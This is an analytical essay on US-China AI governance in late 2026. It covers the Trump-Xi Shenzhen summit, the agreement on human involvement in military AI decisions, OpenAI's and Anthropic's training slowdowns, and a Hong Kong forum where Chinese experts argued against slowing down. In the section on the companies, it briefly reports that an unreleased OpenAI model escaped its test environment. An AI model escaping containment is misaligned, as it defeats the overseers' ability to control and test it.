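Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Xi had promoted cooperation on AI the day before, according to Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the meeting Xi urged the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and to keep the technology under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The men were warm towards each other in public, but Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

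The only specific result an official described was the agreement on military decisions. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying first that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes, and later that no "major" military operation should begin without a human involved. The second version would let AI make many smaller decisions on its own. Either would go further than the statement Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons.

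BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The phrase may just be a generous name for the military agreement, because Bessent mentioned no other. According to the same report, Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it was.

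It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, so the leaders' conversation may count as the next round. Technical experts apparently had no separate session, and neither government has announced any exchange of testing methods. After returning home, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

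### Whether the companies slowed down

In September the Chinese sceptics had good reason to doubt the companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which it called the world's most intelligent model. Anthropic had recently agreed to buy $35 billion of computing power from one supplier and $45 billion from another, and *The Wall Street Journal* noted that Anthropic had not slowed its own work.

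OpenAI had already slowed down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, which is consistent with the pause because the model had probably completed most of its training by then. Altman accepted that the shift would be costly but thought it worthwhile to keep people's confidence in American AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He did not want to stop development, and *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* (Kanchwala) reports that he favoured outside audits and shared standards.

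Anthropic followed on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off the initial training of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. The company wanted the time to protect the model from theft and make it behave more reliably. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety work. Anthropic had already sold its shares to the public by then, so the announcement could not have helped the sale.

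Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). If all of Anthropic's progress stopped for six weeks, the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead. But the delay covers only initial training, not the rest of the company's research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). That is why Lifland's estimate for a delay of this kind was only two or three days. The transfer of 100 people may slow Anthropic more, though nobody has published an estimate.

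So Ma was only partly wrong that no company would slow down, since none slowed down much. Both companies acted without a law, a treaty or a promise from China, which suggests that competitors can sometimes hold back first. But they gave up so little that they hardly risked falling behind. Amodei still rejects a full pause, but he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

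### The Hong Kong forum

Two days after Amodei's announcement, Chinese experts publicly discussed the slowdown at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong, organised by three universities from Hong Kong, Beijing and Singapore. The *South China Morning Post* reported the debate on 3 December, and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the newspaper's account.

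Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI and now sits on a national committee that advises the government on AI strategy, said "development is paramount". He did not want restrictions that held AI back "simply because of one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few company bosses set the pace and wanted evidence and the market to decide it. Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* also describes the speakers as wanting innovation to continue alongside safety measures.

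Both men left more room for restraint than the headlines suggest. Gao would restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, and an AI that builds its own successor might well do both. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where companies innovate under strict safety rules. Aviation regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it, and they ground aircraft that turn out to be dangerous. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, two days before the United States did. Similarly strict rules for frontier models would slow developers considerably.

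Xue Lan, the Tsinghua University dean who chaired the discussion, was more cautious. He warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This complicates Gao's approach, because regulators cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if nobody can recognise them beforehand. Still, Xue is not reported to have endorsed a slowdown.

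These were advisers and academics who could not commit the government. Xinhua, the state news agency, published a report on the forum that night that covers trustworthy AI, education and Hong Kong's role as a bridge to the world, but not the argument over slowing down. Gao objected to a general slowdown itself, and his argument did not depend on chips or on Amodei's motives. This suggests that a fairer American proposal would also meet resistance in Beijing.

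### Why neither government slowed down

American officials most often gave rivalry with China as their reason for not slowing down. If rivalry was the real obstacle, the September summit was a good moment to propose a joint slowdown, because each leader could have made his own restraint depend on the other's. There is no sign that either proposed one. This weakens the explanation but does not refute it, since a leader who expected the other to cheat might not have bothered to ask. Anyone who accepts the explanation should expect Washington to tighten its chip controls again if Chinese models get closer, and should not expect a frightening accident to bring an American halt unless inspectors could check that China had stopped too.

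Disbelief in the danger explains Trump's refusal better. He called the companies' fears a hoax and saw no benefit in guardrails, and a leader who thinks catastrophe very unlikely will race even if a rival holds back. The explanation fits Beijing less well, because Xi talked about human control and the party's journal had just warned about an intelligence explosion. But an official can take a danger seriously and still think it is distant. If disbelief was the main obstacle, policy could change within weeks of an accident that leaders could not dismiss, even if the rivalry stayed as intense. The American restrictions on two models in June are a small example of such a rapid change.

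Much of the anger in the Chinese press came from the complaint that Amodei's plan was one-sided. That complaint cannot explain Trump's refusal, since the plan was meant to keep America ahead. If one-sidedness was what Beijing objected to, it would respond much better to an offer that traded chips for inspections, or that let China catch up during a slowdown. Washington has made no such offer, and its new export rules in November went in the opposite direction. Even if Washington did make one, Gao's speech is a reason to expect a cautious reply.

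A more hopeful view is that governments have to learn to talk about accidents before they can negotiate limits. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than seven weeks later, though they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments before they set up the hotline, and Trump and Xi have had no such shock. If the talks are a first step, the two governments should soon define an incident, name the officials who will respond on the channel and let their experts compare tests. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Another general statement about human control would suggest the dialogue is mainly a way to keep relations friendly while both countries carry on developing AI.
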